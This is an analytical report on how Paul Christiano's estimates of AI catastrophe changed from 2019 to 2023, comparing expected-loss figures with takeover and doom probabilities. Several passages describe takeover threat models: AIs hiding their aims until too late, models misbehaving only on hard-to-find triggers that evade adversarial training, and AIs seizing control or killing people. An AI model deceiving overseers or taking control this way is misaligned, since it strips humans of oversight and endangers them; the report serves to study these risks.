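# Paul Christiano's estimates of AI catastrophe from 2019 to 2023

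## The 10% figure of 2019 and the case for relative optimism

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend for them. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then joined OpenAI and later ran its language model alignment team, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He founded the Alignment Research Center and helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). He later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee, a move he explained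 in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

In August 2019, Christiano said that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. In April 2023, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and of an irreversibly bad future at 46%. The 2019 figure is an expected loss of value, whereas the 2023 figures are probabilities.

### Terms

Christiano uses "alignment" narrowly to mean what he calls intent alignment. An AI system is aligned in this sense if it is trying to do what its operators want, even if it makes mistakes. An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, whether or not they kill people. Extinction means that humans die out, while existential risk also covers survival in a permanently bad future.

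An expected loss is the share of the future's value lost on average. It equals the probability of a bad outcome times the share of value that outcome would destroy, added up across outcomes if there are several. A 10% chance of losing everything, a 20% chance of losing half, and a 40% chance of losing a quarter are all expected losses of 10%, so a reader cannot work out the probability from the 10% figure alone.

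Estimates also differ in what they assume. An all-things-considered estimate already accounts for people's future efforts to prevent the outcome, while a conditional estimate applies only if a stated assumption is true, such as that nobody tries to prevent it.

### What the 10% covered

The number comes from a conversation on 13 August 2019 with Asya Bergal, Ronny Fernandez and Robert Long, who were interviewing researchers with relatively hopeful views for the research group AI Impacts. In the transcript, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he first said that alignment by itself is "like 10% doominess". When Fernandez asked what that meant, Christiano answered that the future is 10% worse in expectation than it would otherwise be because of our failure to align AI, and he agreed that this was a change in expected value. He said that he had made the number up, but that it was less than 50%,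 and more than 10% if AI comes soon. Later he added that anyone who asked him a second time would get all different numbers.

Christiano wanted the figure for a rough calculation about careers. Thorough preparation might cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and one more researcher might contribute a thousandth of that cut, so that researcher might save 1 part in 20,000 of the future's expected value. He thought that was worthwhile. For this calculation, the order of magnitude matters much more than the difference between 10% and 15%.

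The figure excludes most of what people worry about when they discuss AI risk. Christiano counted only cases in which developers try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't trying to. He didn't count harm that people do with an obedient AI. He still expected his estimate to be higher than almost anyone's in the world at large, but lower than anyone's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about AI.

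Christiano also left out a case much closer to the one he counted, in which people build an AI that is trying to do what they want, and that AI later builds a successor that is not. MIRI's researchers tend to treat this as part of the problem, but Christiano called it the AI's fault and not his job. The AI that builds the successor will be smarter than today's researchers and will have its own chance to get things right, so present work is less likely to decide the outcome. He also wanted a clearly defined problem, and compared the case to an AI that builds a nuclear reactor, where some of the danger is a matter for AI researchers and some for people who understand nuclear waste. His goal was to leave the next generation of intelligences, mostly AIs, in about as good a position as humans are in now. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it makes the forecast incomplete, because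 a catastrophe caused by a second-generation AI would be just as bad for humanity and would add nothing to the 10%.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, left out these exclusions when he summarised the interview in his Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that "AI risk" reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, whereas Christiano had spoken only of failed alignment. In the same issue, Shah gave his own estimate of around a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without additional intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. This also leaves 10%, but Shah's figure is the probability of catastrophe without that additional intervention, while Christiano's is a reduction in expected value.

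### From the prior to the saving throws

When Bergal asked why his number was lower than other people's, Christiano started from a prior, his estimate before considering the specific arguments. He thought that people who build an AI will probably build it to do what they want, and that most things can't destroy 10% of the future's expected value, because many such losses would leave almost nothing. He guessed at how much would remain after 100 of them. A hundred successive losses of 10% leave 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 part in 38,000.

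Among the reasons for pessimism, Christiano considered that nobody knows how to build a highly capable AI that reliably does what people want. He divided this difficulty into two problems. The inner alignment problem is that an AI with the wrong aims may behave well for as long as it has to, so its trainers cannot tell it from an AI with the right ones. The outer alignment problem is that the trainers may have no good test of whether an action was right, and so cannot select for right actions. Either problem could be enough to cause a disaster. He was less persuaded by the more general argument that good goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, because programs that do your taxes are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, and people manage to find them. He put the probability that a non-trivial problem exists at about two-thirds.

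Christiano gets from two-thirds to something like 10% through a series of "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that lets a player escape harm. The first is that there may be no real problem. If there is one, people may cope with it just by trying. If it is harder than that, researchers may still work out a solution on paper. If they don't, people may decline to build AIs that destroy everything they value. His last saving throw, which he called somewhat distinctive, was that even an unaligned AI is probably not that bad, though he said this accounted for little of the reduction.

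Christiano put numbers on only two of these possibilities. He gave two-to-one odds that a problem exists and a chance of at least one in three that researchers solve it on paper. An illustration shows how much the other possibilities must lower the risk to bring it to about 10%. If the chances are independent and the chance of a solution on paper is exactly one in three, the probability that a problem exists and nobody solves it on paper is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or 44%. If coping by trial and error and refusing to build the dangerous system each have an even chance of working, the probability that everything fails is 4/9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, or about 11%. These inputs are all moderate, but the result is sensitive to them. If coping and restraint each have a one-in-four chance of working, the probability that everything fails rises to 4/9 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%.

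Christiano also pointed out that the chances aren't independent. A civilisation incompetent enough to fail at the research is more likely to fail at coordination too, so simply multiplying the chances of failure makes the risk look too low. But partial successes can add up. Some theoretical understanding, a problem milder than people feared, decent improvisation and a little restraint might be enough together even if none would be enough alone. He seemed to think that combining partial successes lowers the risk more than the link between failures raises it, but he didn't argue for this.

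Christiano's hopes for a solution on paper came from his background as a theorist. He said that if you generate algorithm problems at random, many will be impossible, and many of the possible ones can be solved with a year of effort, or with ten or a hundred years. He thought problems that are possible but take a huge effort are rare, especially when they can be stated cleanly. He had also tried enough problems that seemed hopeless but were solved after a decade to think that early failure on alignment proves little. By a solution, he meant that researchers would know they had "nailed it" and would need no extra engineering.

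Rohin Shah accepted the pattern for clean problems but doubted that alignment is one of them, since nobody can state it formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". Christiano had partly conceded this, saying that the messier a problem is, the more likely it is to just take a lot of work. Shah's summary says clean problems are solved within 10 years, while *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) says 100. The difference matters because a solution that takes 100 years would come too late if advanced AI arrives in 30. Christiano's confidence in finding a solution still grew. By spring 2021, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he gave about 50-50 odds of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should just work, and he described this as his biggest disagreement with the people around him.

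### MIRI's contrary view

MIRI's researchers disagreed at nearly every step. The interview gives their position only in Christiano's words, and he said he did not understand other people's views that well.

They thought a solution on paper was unlikely, with a chance perhaps close to zero. They also doubted that trial and error would work, as much because of how organisations behave as because of theory. In their view, doing something right is generally much harder than doing it at all. Once theory has shown that alignment adds even a little difficulty, a giant organisation has to deal with that difficulty when getting anything to work already takes it many steps, and many such organisations will be trying at once. Christiano did not really rebut this. He thought most of the disagreement was about how hard the problem is to begin with, although he also said the big question between optimists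 and pessimists was whether the common view in machine learning is right that trying a bunch of things and fixing problems as they come up will probably work.

MIRI often draws an analogy with evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproductive success and produced people with goals of their own. Christiano replied with an analogy to animal breeding. He thought that trying to breed a docile, friendly animal modestly smarter than humans might well work. MIRI's answer, as he understood it, is that such an animal would not stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence or situation. He didn't see why it would need to, since each generation could help breed a slightly smarter one that was also friendly. MIRI's researchers seemed to expect this process to break down gradually over the generations, while he expected smarter and smarter minds to be working to prevent that. Neither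 side had an argument that persuaded the other, and he called this part of the debate fresh and raw.

The dispute over technical methods was more concrete. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model misbehaves and training it on them. One known gap is that a model might misbehave only when its input meets a condition that is easy for the model to check but hard for anyone to satisfy, so the search never finds the failure. Christiano hoped to close this gap with formal verification or with interpretability, which means examining a model's internals to see what its behaviour depends on. MIRI's researchers thought such methods miss the essence of the problem. Christiano wanted to know how they knew what it was, when hardly any candidate solutions had yet failed.

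Christiano's disagreement with MIRI about persuasion bears most directly on the 10%. MIRI's researchers believed that the difficulty was already known, and they concluded from other scientists' indifference that evidence would not persuade people. Christiano was not yet convinced that the problem was hard, so the indifference didn't surprise him. If it did turn out to be hard, he expected the case for that to be much clearer by then, which would give people a reason to stop. He allowed that he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem were insolubly hard and no better evidence of that ever appeared. This concession is larger than it sounds, because the inner alignment problem is about AIs that hide their aims until it is too late to respond, and in that case good evidence might not arrive in time.

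### An objection to the prior

Readers of Shah's newsletter on the forum LessWrong criticized the claim that few things can reduce the expected value of the future by 10%. One of them took the argument to be that large negative effects must be unlikely because we agree that the future has a good deal of expected value. The reader questioned that premise, since the future may face many grave dangers and have little expected value left.

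A reply in the same discussion defended the argument by imagining two kinds of world. Fragile worlds contain 100 dangers that each cut the future's value by 10%, and robust worlds contain none. A robust world is worth tens of thousands of times as much as a fragile one. Even if 99% of possible worlds are fragile, the robust 1% account for more than 99% of the expected value, so people should mostly act as if the world were robust.

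The objector was rightly unsatisfied, because the question was what is probable and the reply explains where the value is. A person falling from a 90-storey building will almost certainly die, even though most of the expected value lies in the cases where a net happens to be waiting. Another reader doubted that the argument works even as advice, because if robust worlds turn out well whatever anyone does, effort is wasted on them and people should act as though their world were fragile. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Rohin Shah cross-posted the newsletter, a commenter imagined that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war were each certain to ruin the future if nobody worked on them. Fixing one would then gain nothing unless the other two were also fixed, which would gain almost everything.

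The prior therefore fails as a claim about probability. Even if it is accepted, it limits only how many such dangers there can be. Five losses of 10% would still leave 59% of the value, and AI could easily be one of the five. But the reply does bring out a feature of the 10% figure, which is that a failure adds to the expected loss only where there was something to lose. Suppose that in half of possible worlds something else ruins the future anyway, and that alignment fails in 50% of those worlds and in 10% of the others. The overall probability of failure is 30%, but the expected loss is only 10% of the value the future would otherwise have, because the failures in the ruined worlds destroy nothing further.

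### The same measure in December 2021

When Filan interviewed him in December 2021, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Filan asked whether this was the loss if alignment definitely fails, and Christiano said the figure was unconditional. He still held to the argument from the prior, remarking that there can't be many 20% hits before no potential is left. The figure also still excluded other dangers from AI. Of these, the one that scared him most was that people who leave much of their thinking to machines might come to want things they would now regret wanting. Since he had called the original 10% made up, a range that starts at the same number is weak evidence that his view had changed.

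Christiano was more definite than in 2019 about how bad a failure could be. If people mess up alignment "maximally", he put the loss at close to 100%, short of the full amount only because the result would probably be not quite as bad as a barren Earth. He imagined machines doing virtually all the important cognitive work, as if every human had ten bad employees. People would have no comparably efficient way to get things done, and by the time they wanted to take the work back, the machines could stop them. By default he expected little open conflict. Humans would understand less and less of what was happening, like a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything. They could survive this and still lose nearly all of the future's potential value.

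If every alignment failure were as bad as possible, an expected loss of 10% to 20% would imply a probability of failure only slightly higher. Milder failures cause smaller losses, so the more common they are, the higher the probability of failure must be to produce the same expected loss. Christiano did not say how common he expected milder failures to be, and in 2019 he had thought that an unaligned AI was "probably not that bad".

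## The figures of April 2023 and how they fit together

In April 2023, sixteen months after his interview with Filan, Christiano gave two new numbers on Bankless, a podcast that mostly covers cryptocurrency. The episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), came out on 22 April. The hosts asked him about the "doom scenario" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky expects an extremely fast transformation once people develop AI, and that his own view was a little less extreme. He described a more gradual acceleration and put the overall chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at about 50-50.

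He also gave a 10% to 20% chance to a narrower outcome, which Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quoted as "A.I. takeover [with] many, most humans dead". The journalist added the word "with", and it is unclear whether the range covers every takeover or only the deadly ones. Hoffman, one of the hosts, mentioned only the lower figure in the announcement *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, describing it as the chance of misalignment leading to catastrophe for the human race and leaving out takeover, deaths and the 50-50 figure.

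On 27 April, Christiano published a short post on LessWrong, *My views on "doom"*, that answered several versions of the question separately. He said in the comments that he wrote it largely because some people had misinterpreted the numbers he quoted on a podcast.

### Two distinctions

Christiano first separated dying from having a bad future. He thought there was a good chance of a bad future in which people survive, and AI takeover was an important example. He counted an outcome as a takeover only if the AIs in charge neither share human values nor care a lot about helping people. He allowed that a takeover might not be objectively terrible, but humanity would have given up control over its destiny, which he thought was pretty bad in expectation.

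His second distinction was between dying now and dying later. People might survive AI itself, but AI and other technologies could speed up change so much that something else kills them soon afterwards. Christiano wouldn't call such deaths "from AI", but they would still come soon in calendar time, and he wasn't sure most people would find the distinction comforting.

On its episode page, Bankless titled the part of the conversation where Christiano gave the 50-50 figure "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". But the figure seems to have included futures in which most people survive, as well as deaths that Christiano would not blame on AI.

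### The breakdown

Christiano gave three main probabilities and divided each into parts. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces the list and charts it. "Powerful AI" here means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
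| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Irreversibly messed up future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other lasting failures |

The parts in each row add up to its total, but the three totals overlap, so they cannot be added together. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is counted in both the first and second rows. The chance of a takeover or mass death is therefore 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%, and the third row adds only the 9% for mass death without a takeover to the 22% for takeover. The two 15% figures are unrelated. One is for takeover by AI that humans build, and the other is for failures that involve neither a takeover nor mass death.

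The same numbers can be rearranged into futures that do not overlap:

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, most humans dead within ten years | 11% |
| Takeover, most humans still alive after ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, most humans dead within ten years | 9% |
| No takeover, most humans alive, future irreversibly messed up | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

So in 26 of the 46 percentage points, most people are still alive after ten years. The second distinction is harder to see in the numbers, because Christiano's 9% combines deaths caused directly by building AI with deaths during the rapid change that follows, and he did not say how much belongs to each.

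Christiano's 15% includes any AI takeover that happens before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. The 7% is for the case he had left out of his 10% in 2019, in which the first AIs don't take over but later build smarter ones that do.

The total of 46% is approximate, partly because the takeover figure has no time limit, whereas the 46% covers only the ten years after powerful AI. When readers asked about this, Christiano replied that almost all the takeover probability falls within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. The ten years start when people build powerful AI, whenever that is, so none of these figures is a forecast for a particular date.

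Christiano also used the word "extinction" loosely. By "most humans die", he meant that more than half of all people are killed, yet when he added up the 46% he described the same 9% as "extinction". A war that killed 60% of people and left the rest able to recover would belong in the second row of his list but arguably not in the third. He admitted to being imprecise and thought the two probabilities were fairly close, but he wasn't sure exactly what his view was. He also said that the probability of more than half of humanity being killed was close to the fraction he expected to be killed on average. That fits if such disasters usually kill nearly everyone. If they usually killed 60%, a 20% chance of one would add only 12 percentage points to the average, and smaller disasters would have to account for the rest.

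### With and without efforts at prevention

One reader asked whether Christiano had assumed that people would try to prevent these outcomes. He answered that he had, and called his numbers all-things-considered estimates. He also gave some conditional estimates in reply to a reader who put the risk of extinction, takeover or disempowerment above 95% unless society radically changed course.

Christiano's first answer was a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He was somewhat optimistic that the problem might be easy enough for companies to solve anyway, because they want a good product or because their staff and leaders are modestly concerned. Another reader objected that even if some companies were careful, many others would not be. Christiano thought it was unclear whether that mixture would lead to a takeover. He was imagining a world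 without a wave of new laws against AI, where police and armies could still buy AI systems to enforce the law and win wars.

He then revised the comparison, saying that 50% was closer to his estimate for takeover by AI that humans build if nobody tries to avoid it, and that the matching all-things-considered figure was 15%. The correction raises the share of takeovers he seems to expect efforts to prevent from a little over half (a fall from 50% to 22%) to 70% (a fall from 50% to 15%). If people never tried to avoid it, he thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, perhaps 80% to 90%, provided nothing else went wrong first.

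These conditional figures are shakier than the others because it is hard to say what "no effort" would mean. A company that fixes a dangerous model because customers would refuse to buy it is preventing a takeover whether or not it intends to. Christiano called the ambiguity serious, noting that voluntary measures are hard to separate from government regulation. He also doubted that a world with no effort was a fully coherent idea. The gap between 50% and 15% does not measure what alignment researchers were achieving in 2023 either. When a reader asked how much more pessimistic he would be if they all quit, he said his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way.

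Christiano took the gap between his 50% and the reader's 95% as a sign of real disagreement, because no argument had yet persuaded him that takeover is a very strong default. He suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would raise the 22% to 44%. The reader later explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people try proves inadequate to the actual danger, rather than that nobody tries. That assumption already includes much of the failure, so the gap between 95% and 50% reflects less disagreement than it seems to.

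### Deaths after a takeover

Christiano seems to have believed that most people would die in about half of all takeovers. Dividing the 11% by the 22% gives that share, and in another LessWrong discussion he put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". A reader pointed out that the division isn't quite right, because the 11% counts only deaths within ten years and the 22% has no such limit. If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that kills most people later than that, the share would be 14/22, or 64%. Christiano remarked that nearly all takeovers would come within ten years, but this only partly resolves the problem, since an AI could take over in the ninth year and most people could die in the fifteenth.

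Christiano attributed this high survival rate after an AI takeover mainly to the possibility that AI systems would care a small amount about humans. He thought this concern could plausibly come from several sources, including ordinary morality and messy values. He also mentioned acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another's choices.

A small amount of concern for humans might be enough for an AI to spare them, because doing so would take few of its resources. Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. To spare them, the AI would mainly have to keep the Earth livable while it expanded its industry, which he thought would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more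 than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Even a faint preference for or against human survival would therefore outweigh the gain in resources.

Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs as a group gain little by expanding a few days sooner, but one AI could take a much larger share from its rivals by doing so. Weak AIs might also kill many people during the takeover, to carry out a threat or because they had no other way to make humans harmless. Other AIs might have goals that leave no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely than a completely indifferent AI killing everyone for the resources.

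Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists similar causes but makes industrial expansion one of the three main causes. It treats death as the default result of that expansion if keeping humans alive would require the AIs to give up more than they are motivated to. Christiano also compared what the AIs would have to give up with how much they would care about humans, so the disagreement is about the amounts.

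Christiano had been responding to a post arguing that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Its author replied that an AI with some concern for "something kinda like humans" might build an optimised imitation of humanity instead of keeping the actual people. Another reader argued that a preference that leads a weak AI to keep humans alive could stop doing so in a far more intelligent AI that pursued it to the limit. Both are good objections to the argument that humans would probably survive because keeping them alive would take few resources. The AI must care about the right thing as well as care enough. Christiano said he hadn't thought deeply about the question, since a probability of 10%, 50% or 90% that everyone dies in a takeover would make little difference to his priorities.

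### Lasting failures without a takeover

The final 15% covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments while technology is changing quickly. One reader was struck that Christiano put this risk so close to that of takeover, and thought reducing it might be a neglected opportunity to do good. Another answered that this risk is probably much harder to influence because it comes later, when people already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour.

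A commenter with a similar takeover estimate of 24% was more sceptical of catastrophe without a takeover, because the world seemed robust enough that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano replied that he also thought the world reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other lasting failures, where nothing would push events back on course. The commenter agreed.

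Since the 46% covers so many kinds of failure, readers also had trouble knowing what to call it. One doubted that "AI risk" was the right name, saying that most of the 46% isn't "from AI" in Christiano's sense, but this may be wrong. Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points, so if AI directly caused even two points of the 9%, most of the total would be from AI. The total also gives equal weight to futures of very different quality. Another reader contrasted the world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with one devoted to torture and asked how likely each was. Christiano's breakdown doesn't give separate probabilities for such futures, so the 46% cannot be read as an expected loss.

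The remaining 54% is just as mixed. When Young posted the charts, a commenter called yefreitor objected to treating "good" and "irreversibly messed up" as the only two kinds of future, giving the example of an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power. That world would not be good, but it might not be irreversible, because the dictator could mellow over thousands of years. A 90% chance of a thousand years of tyranny, after which the future would be open again, would be a reason to slow down even if the long-run future were almost certain to be excellent.

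The objection is sound, but it applies to the label "good" rather than the 46%, because Christiano gave no probability for good futures. To deal with this problem, the commenter with the 24% estimate had reserved 33% for outcomes that fit none of the expected categories, leaving 31% for doom and 36% for futures that turn out fine. Christiano's 54% includes all such unclassified outcomes, along with any future that goes irreversibly wrong more than ten years after powerful AI arrives.

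## Whether the numbers show a rise

Christiano's estimates were 10% in 2019 and 22% and 46% in 2023. He may have become more pessimistic, he may have been answering different questions, or the gaps may be no bigger than the imprecision of his guesses. More than one of these can be true.

### The case that he became more pessimistic

Christiano's forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive are some of the better evidence that he changed his mind. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that the loss would be more than 10% if AI came soon, so an earlier expected date should raise his estimate. In December 2021, he told Filan there was a 5% to 10% chance that within 10 years AI would make most human work much faster and then take over most jobs, with about a 25% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. In 2023, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano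 — Preventing an AI takeover*. If both forecasts refer to the same level of AI, which the podcast's summary does not specify, his probability for around 2040 rose from 25% to 40%.

But a shift of that size would not raise the expected loss by much. If AI that arrives by 2040 reduces the future's expected value by 20%, and AI that arrives later reduces it by 8%, then a 25% chance of early arrival gives an overall expected loss of 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 8% = 11%. A 40% chance gives 12.8%. For a much larger rise, Christiano would also have had to think that AI arriving at any given date was more dangerous than he had thought before.

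At least one reader of his April 2023 post, whose own estimate of the chance of an irreversibly bad future was 80% to 90%, was surprised by how high Christiano's numbers were, having thought his figure was closer to 20% than 50%. This surprise doesn't show that his estimate had risen, because the reader was comparing the 46%, which covers every kind of lasting failure, with a number remembered from somewhere else. The 10% to 20% that Christiano gave Filan was the expected loss from failed alignment alone.

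Shortly before the post, on 13 March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a similar number for Christiano, 10% to 20%, in a list of several people's estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). Alexander introduced the list with a sentence about the risk of human extinction, but the text accompanying the audio version from SSC Podcast (2023) mentions only "the risk". He gave no source for Christiano's number, but it matches the 2021 range. If he took it from there, he turned an expected loss of value into a probability of extinction.

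Even if the list is right about what the number measured, the number is not evidence of a rise. Six weeks later, Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, including 11% from an AI takeover. Both figures fit Alexander's range. Christiano's estimate seems to have more than doubled only if one compares his March figure for extinction with his April figure for all lasting failures.

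### The numbers that other people quoted

People who collected risk estimates were fairly careful with the 2019 figure. Aird (2020), who built a database of such estimates for the research group Convergence Analysis, recorded it as the amount by which failed alignment, narrowly defined, reduces the expected value of the future. He also quoted Christiano's warnings that the number was made up. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, the post introducing the database, he warned that many estimates were little more than quick guesses and that it was often hard to tell what they measured.

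A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reports a survey of 44 people working on long-term AI questions, illustrates the difficulty. The commenter observed that the survey's answers were notably higher than Christiano's estimate, adding that his covered only one type of alignment failure. Christiano also estimated an expected loss of the future's value, 10%, whereas respondents estimated the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI didn't do what its deployers intended. Their median answer was 30%. If such failures reduced the future's value by a third on average, a 30% chance of one would also be an expected loss of 10%.

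On 1 December 2023, seven months after Christiano published his breakdown, AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* still listed the 2019 figure as his most recent estimate. The table correctly described the figure as how much worse the future is in expectation, but listed it as 0.1 under "Probability". Someone who compared the table with newspaper reports would have seen what looked like a rise from 10% to 50%.

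Two headlines about Christiano's Bankless interview used different numbers. Bove's in *Fortune* used his 10% to 20% for takeover, while TechRadar's used his 50%. A gap this large between two headlines therefore doesn't have to mean that he changed his mind.

When Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in April 2024, news reports repeated the 50% figure. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) introduced him as someone who had once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. Further down, the article quoted both podcast figures, but not the breakdown he had published almost a year before. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* carried an Ars Technica report that also described him as known for the 50% prediction. According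 to that report, some people feared that appointing an "AI doomer" would encourage unscientific thinking.

Alignment researchers considered Christiano a relative optimist in 2019 because they were comparing him with MIRI, while journalists later called him a "doomer" because they were comparing him with the public. The different labels don't necessarily mean that his views had changed.

Other lists changed the 50% or left out parts of the breakdown. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, described Christiano's view as cumulative risk reaching 50% "when you get to human-level AI", though he had said shortly after that point. PauseAI did warn that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague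 Nate Soares, quotes the 20% and the 46% with their definitions. It leaves out the 22% for takeover, so readers can't tell that 9 of the 20 points are for deaths without a takeover.

According to the same page, a single high probability of doom doesn't show whether someone thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or thinks it could but won't. The page's recommendation is to give separate estimates for different responses by society. Christiano had partly done this with his estimates for a world in which nobody tries to prevent a takeover.

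How much Christiano seems to differ from other people also depends on which quantity is compared. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast in 2025 that his probability of doom was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that extinction makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's probability of doom, but at most 20/46, or 43%, of Christiano's. Christiano's probability of doom is almost four times Buterin's, but his 20% for mass death is only about twice Buterin's figure for extinction, and some of that 20% is for disasters that leave survivors.

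None of these lists, articles and comments compares the 2019 figure directly with those of 2023.

### Converting takeover risk into expected loss

Comparing the figures requires putting them in the same unit, by multiplying each 2023 probability by the average share of the future's value that the outcome would destroy. The calculation below is this report's own, and the shares of value lost are assumptions.

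| Probability given in 2023 | Expected loss if half the value is lost | If two thirds is lost | If 90% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, takeover by AI that humans build | 7.5% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 22%, any AI takeover | 11% | 14.7% | 19.8% |
| 46%, any irreversibly messed up future | 23% | 30.7% | 41.4% |

If takeover has a 15% chance of happening and would destroy two thirds of the future's value, the expected loss is 10%, the same as the 2019 figure. If it would destroy 90% of the value, the expected loss is 13.5%, which is within the 2021 range of 10% to 20%.

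The 15% is the closest match to the 2019 figure because both concern AI that people build themselves. The 22% also counts takeover by the smarter AI that those systems build, and the 46% adds 24 points for failures that can happen without any misaligned AI. A 46% chance of failure would produce an expected loss of 10% only if the average failure destroyed just over a fifth of the future's value, which hardly fits the words "irreversibly messed up".

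Christiano had these wider dangers in mind well before he put numbers on them. He told Filan in 2021 that failed alignment accounted for a minority of humanity's failure to reach its potential. If an expected loss of 10% to 20% was less than half of the total, the total was more than 20% to 40%. This suggests that a large number for all causes together would not have surprised him in 2021, although it isn't the same measure as the 46%. He also asked whether people should count a nuclear war in a world sped up by AI as an AI risk, just as they might call nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. In the 2023 breakdown, such a war falls under the 9% for mass death without a takeover.

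The 15% is still not fully comparable with the 2019 figure. Misaligned AI can waste some of the future's value without taking over, which adds to the expected loss but not to the 15%. If a tenth of the value were lost this way in a fifth of all futures, the expected loss would rise by 2 percentage points. The 15% also includes any takeover that happens before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete, so it may cover some early cases of AI building worse AI that the 2019 figure excluded. The multiplication also assumes that takeover is no more likely in futures that would have gone badly anyway.

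The biggest uncertainty is the share of value lost. In 2021 Christiano said that the worst alignment failures destroy close to 100% of the value, which supports an assumption like 90%. In 2019 he had said that unaligned AI is "probably not that bad", which supports a lower figure. In 2023 he said only that takeover was pretty bad in expectation.

Two thirds is the share that makes the numbers agree, so the calculation shows that the 2019 and 2023 figures are compatible, but not that Christiano's view stayed the same. If in 2019 he had in mind a 20% chance of takeover with half the value lost, he had become less worried about takeover by 2023. If he had in mind an 11% chance with 90% lost, he had become more worried, but the rise would be from 11% to 15%, far less than the jump from 10% to 46%.

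### How much the imprecision can explain

In the April 2023 post, Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". This was presumably a joke, but it can be read numerically. One significant figure distinguishes about ten values for each factor of ten, so half a figure would distinguish about the square root of ten, or roughly three. Each value is then a little more than twice the previous one. Starting from 10%, the next two values are 22% and 46%, which happen to be his two 2023 figures. On this scale, 10% and 22% are adjacent, so he could not reliably tell them apart even if they measured the same thing.

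He also wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes new evidence was the reason, but normally the number was an imprecise measure of a belief that changes from day to day. The odds are one to two at 33%, even at 50% and about two to one at 66%, so on a given day they might be half or double their middle value. If the same holds for the 15%, he might have said anything from 8% to 26%. With between two thirds and 90% of the value lost, the expected loss would be from about 5% to 23%, a range that includes all his estimates from 2019 and 2021.

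The same variation would put the 46% anywhere between 30% and 63%. Imprecision of this kind is enough to explain the gap between 10% and 15%, but explaining the gap between 10% and 46% also requires taking into account the difference between the questions.

Christiano had made a similar remark in 2019, saying that his day-to-day inconsistency was large relative to how much his views actually changed in a day. This does not rule out a real change over several years, because a steady trend accumulates, unlike daily inconsistency. A drift of one hundredth of a percentage point a day would be impossible to notice, but it would add up to 13.5 points over the 1,353 days between the interview and the post.

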